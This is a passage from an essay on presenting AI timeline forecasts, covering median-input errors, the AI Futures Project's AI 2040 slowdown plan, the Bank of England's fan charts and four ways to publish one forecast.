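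The random draw would also set the date of AGI, which can be awkward. In the lognormal illustration, a single draw has a 10% chance of putting AGI before November 2026 and a 10% chance of putting it after December 2030. The authors can avoid this by generating thousands of paths, keeping those in which AGI arrives in the year they want, and picking one of these at random. The story then has the date they chose and about as many surprises as such a future would really have.

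Drawing events at random from a list would answer Harms's complaint about smoothness, but it wouldn't protect the authors from ridicule. If the draw produced a war over Taiwan in May 2026, critics could correctly say that the war was unlikely. The authors could reply that they hadn't picked it, provided they had published the list and the method beforehand and hadn't kept drawing until they got a story they liked. They would also have to build the list by judgement, since a model of computing power and research speed doesn't include scandals or terrorist attacks.

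#### Setting every input to its median

Running the model once with median inputs is far simpler, and anyone can repeat the run and change one input at a time to see its effect. But the AI Futures Project warns that the resulting date can be far from the median.

Suppose AGI needs a new algorithm and a new source of training data. Each is equally likely to become available at any time between the start of 2026 and the start of 2034, and neither affects the other. The median for each is the start of 2030, so a run with both inputs at their medians has AGI arriving then. But each has only a 50% chance of being ready by that date, so the chance that both are ready is 25%.

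The chance that both are ready within t years of the start of 2026 is (t/8)². It reaches 50% when t is 8 × √0.5, or about 5.7 years, which is August 2031.

If either the algorithm or the data alone would be enough, the error is in the opposite direction. The chance that at least one is ready within t years is 1 − (1 − t/8)², which reaches 50% after about 2.3 years, in May 2028.

| What AGI needs | Date with median inputs | Chance of AGI by that date | True median |
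|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm only | January 2030 | 50% | January 2030 |
| Both | January 2030 | 25% | August 2031 |
| Either one | January 2030 | 75% | May 2028 |

Setting a model's inputs to their medians gives the same date as taking the median of its simulated dates if only one input is uncertain and raising it always moves the date in the same direction. The two dates also match if the wait is an amount of work divided by a speed, and the work and the speed follow independent lognormal distributions. Real models of AI progress have several uncertain inputs, some of which hold progress up while others offer a way around, so nobody can tell without running the simulation whether the median-input date will be too early or too late.

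This method also produces a smooth path, in which every trend takes its middle value and nothing surprising happens. It is a good way to explain how the model works, but as a story it has the same fault as AI 2027.

### AI 2040, a plan with a date

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which uses its date in a recommendation instead of a forecast. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The authors think the plan is plausible enough to aim for, but they don't expect it to happen. They gave it or something like it a 5–20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast.

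Unlike 2027, the 2040 date depends on how long a slowdown can safely last, which Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Arms control agreements can collapse. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. *Introducing Plan A* gives an estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of the world's existing AI chips, and that a government secretly using them would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion. But as chips and algorithms improve, someone could eventually train a dangerous AI on a few hidden computers. These considerations suggest ending the slowdown within ten or twenty years.

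In the story, governments hand some of their powers to the AIs in 2040, and the AIs start an intelligence explosion soon afterward. Alexander writes that this timing is "just for narrative flow". If the AIs of the time advised waiting until 2100 to be sure of safety, he thinks people should wait.

The team had been unable to write a realistic long slowdown for AI 2027. This time it assumed that America makes only good decisions while other countries behave as they naturally would, which is acceptable in a recommendation but not in a forecast.

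*AI 2040* does include something closer to a forecast, which is that superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the two governments had not acted decisively. The authors' own forecasts from about that time were as follows.

| Whose date | Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040*, without intervention | July 2026 | Superintelligence | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 |
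| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | end of 2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2033 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 |

A 2030 date for superintelligence is about right for Kokotajlo or, if anything, a little late. It comes a year or so after his medians for AGI and for automated research, and in AI 2027 the step from automated research to superintelligence took four months. The date is clearly early for Lifland, whose April median for AGI was three years later, even though AGI is easier to reach than superintelligence. As with AI 2027, the default date is close to the lead author's view, and a co-author expected events to take longer.

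This matters less than it did in 2025, because the year in the title doesn't depend on it. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, readers can't say the plan failed, because perhaps nobody tried it. The group also explained itself sooner this time, calling the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" in the opening lines of its announcement and saying in the next paragraph where the year 2040 comes from.

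But people who see only the title could now make the opposite mistake and think that AI 2027 has moved its forecast to 2040, ten years later than the date it gave for a world that carries on as it is. That mistake would be worse than the old one for anyone who wants governments to prepare.

The 2030 date soon began to look late too. The group spent about a year on the project, and four months after it came out, everyone who wrote the November forecast expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

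### The Bank of England's fan charts

Central banks were publishing uncertain forecasts long before AI forecasters were. From 1996 the Bank of England presented its inflation forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands that widen into the future and are darkest around the most likely path. The Bank's committee thought there was a 90% chance that inflation on any given date would fall inside the fan. The Bank also published the figures behind the chart, including the mode, median and mean for each quarter.

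The three figures differ when the committee thinks inflation is more likely to fall on one side of the mode than the other. To draw a lopsided curve, the Bank joined the left half of one bell curve to the right half of a wider or narrower one, with the peak at the mode. If the left half has spread σ₁ and the right half has spread σ₂, the chance that inflation comes in below the mode is σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂), and the mean is the mode plus √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁).

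For example, the mode of an inflation forecast might be 2%, with spreads of 1 percentage point below it and 1.5 above. Inflation then has a 40% chance of being below 2%. The median is about 2.3% and the mean about 2.4%. A newspaper that reported only the 2% would omit the committee's view that inflation was more likely to be above 2% than below it. Similarly, a newspaper that reported only 2027 omitted the authors' view that AGI would probably come later.

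In principle, the Bank of England's fan charts are the format that AI 2027's critics wanted, with every statistic labelled and published on a regular schedule. The Bank used them for decades. But in April 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, advised the Bank to drop them. It had commissioned his review after failing to foresee the high inflation of 2021 and 2022. He thought the charts had weak conceptual foundations and added little to what the Bank could say more directly. They also attracted little public attention.

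The width of a fan chart is even harder to justify for AI. The Bank based the width of its fan mainly on the size of its past errors, adjusted by the committee's judgement. It had years of quarterly forecasts to compare with actual inflation, and the fan was still a poor guide when a pandemic and a war caused unusually large errors. AGI will arrive once at most, so forecasters have no such record and have to rely on their own judgement to set the width.

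Bernanke wanted the Bank to describe the risks in words and to publish alternative scenarios beside its main forecast, showing, for example, what would happen if energy prices rose sharply. This is nearly the reverse of what critics of AI 2027 wanted, which was less narrative and more information about the probability distribution. But the two positions are compatible, because the Bank's scenarios would appear next to a central forecast that everyone knows is the Bank's expectation, and readers of AI 2027 had no such forecast in front of them.

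Journalists and economists followed the Bank's forecasts closely, but he found that most of the public took no notice of the fan chart. A better chart may therefore not solve the problem.

### One forecast in four formats

The lognormal illustration assumes a forecast made at the start of April 2025, and its most likely year is 2027. Its 10th percentile is in about November 2026, its median in April 2028 and its 90th percentile in about December 2030. An author with these beliefs could present them in any of the following ways.

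| Format | What the author would publish |
|---|---|
| Story dated at the median | A story in which AGI arrives in April 2028, with the note "We think AGI is as likely to come before this date as after it." |
| Percentile first | A story in which AGI arrives at the end of 2027, under the line "We think there is a 43% chance that AGI comes this soon, and a 57% chance that it takes longer." |
| Range first | "There is an 80% chance that AGI arrives between November 2026 and December 2030. It is as likely to come before April 2028 as after." |
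| Several stories | Three stories, with AGI in February 2027, April 2028 and February 2030, each marked "This story stands for a third of our forecast." |

In Alexander's wording, the second would be a "57th percentile fast" scenario, which is accurate but hardly anyone would understand it.

The range needs its second sentence because many readers would otherwise take the middle of the range as the best guess. The middle is November 2028, about seven months after the median, because the late side of the range is longer than the early side.

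The dates of the three stories come from dividing the forecast into three periods in which AGI is equally likely to arrive: before September 2027, between then and late December 2028, and later. Each story is set at the median of its period, which puts them at the 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles. The first two stories are 14 months apart and the last two are 22 months apart, which reflects the forecast's long late tail. There is still about a one-in-six chance that AGI arrives later than the latest story.
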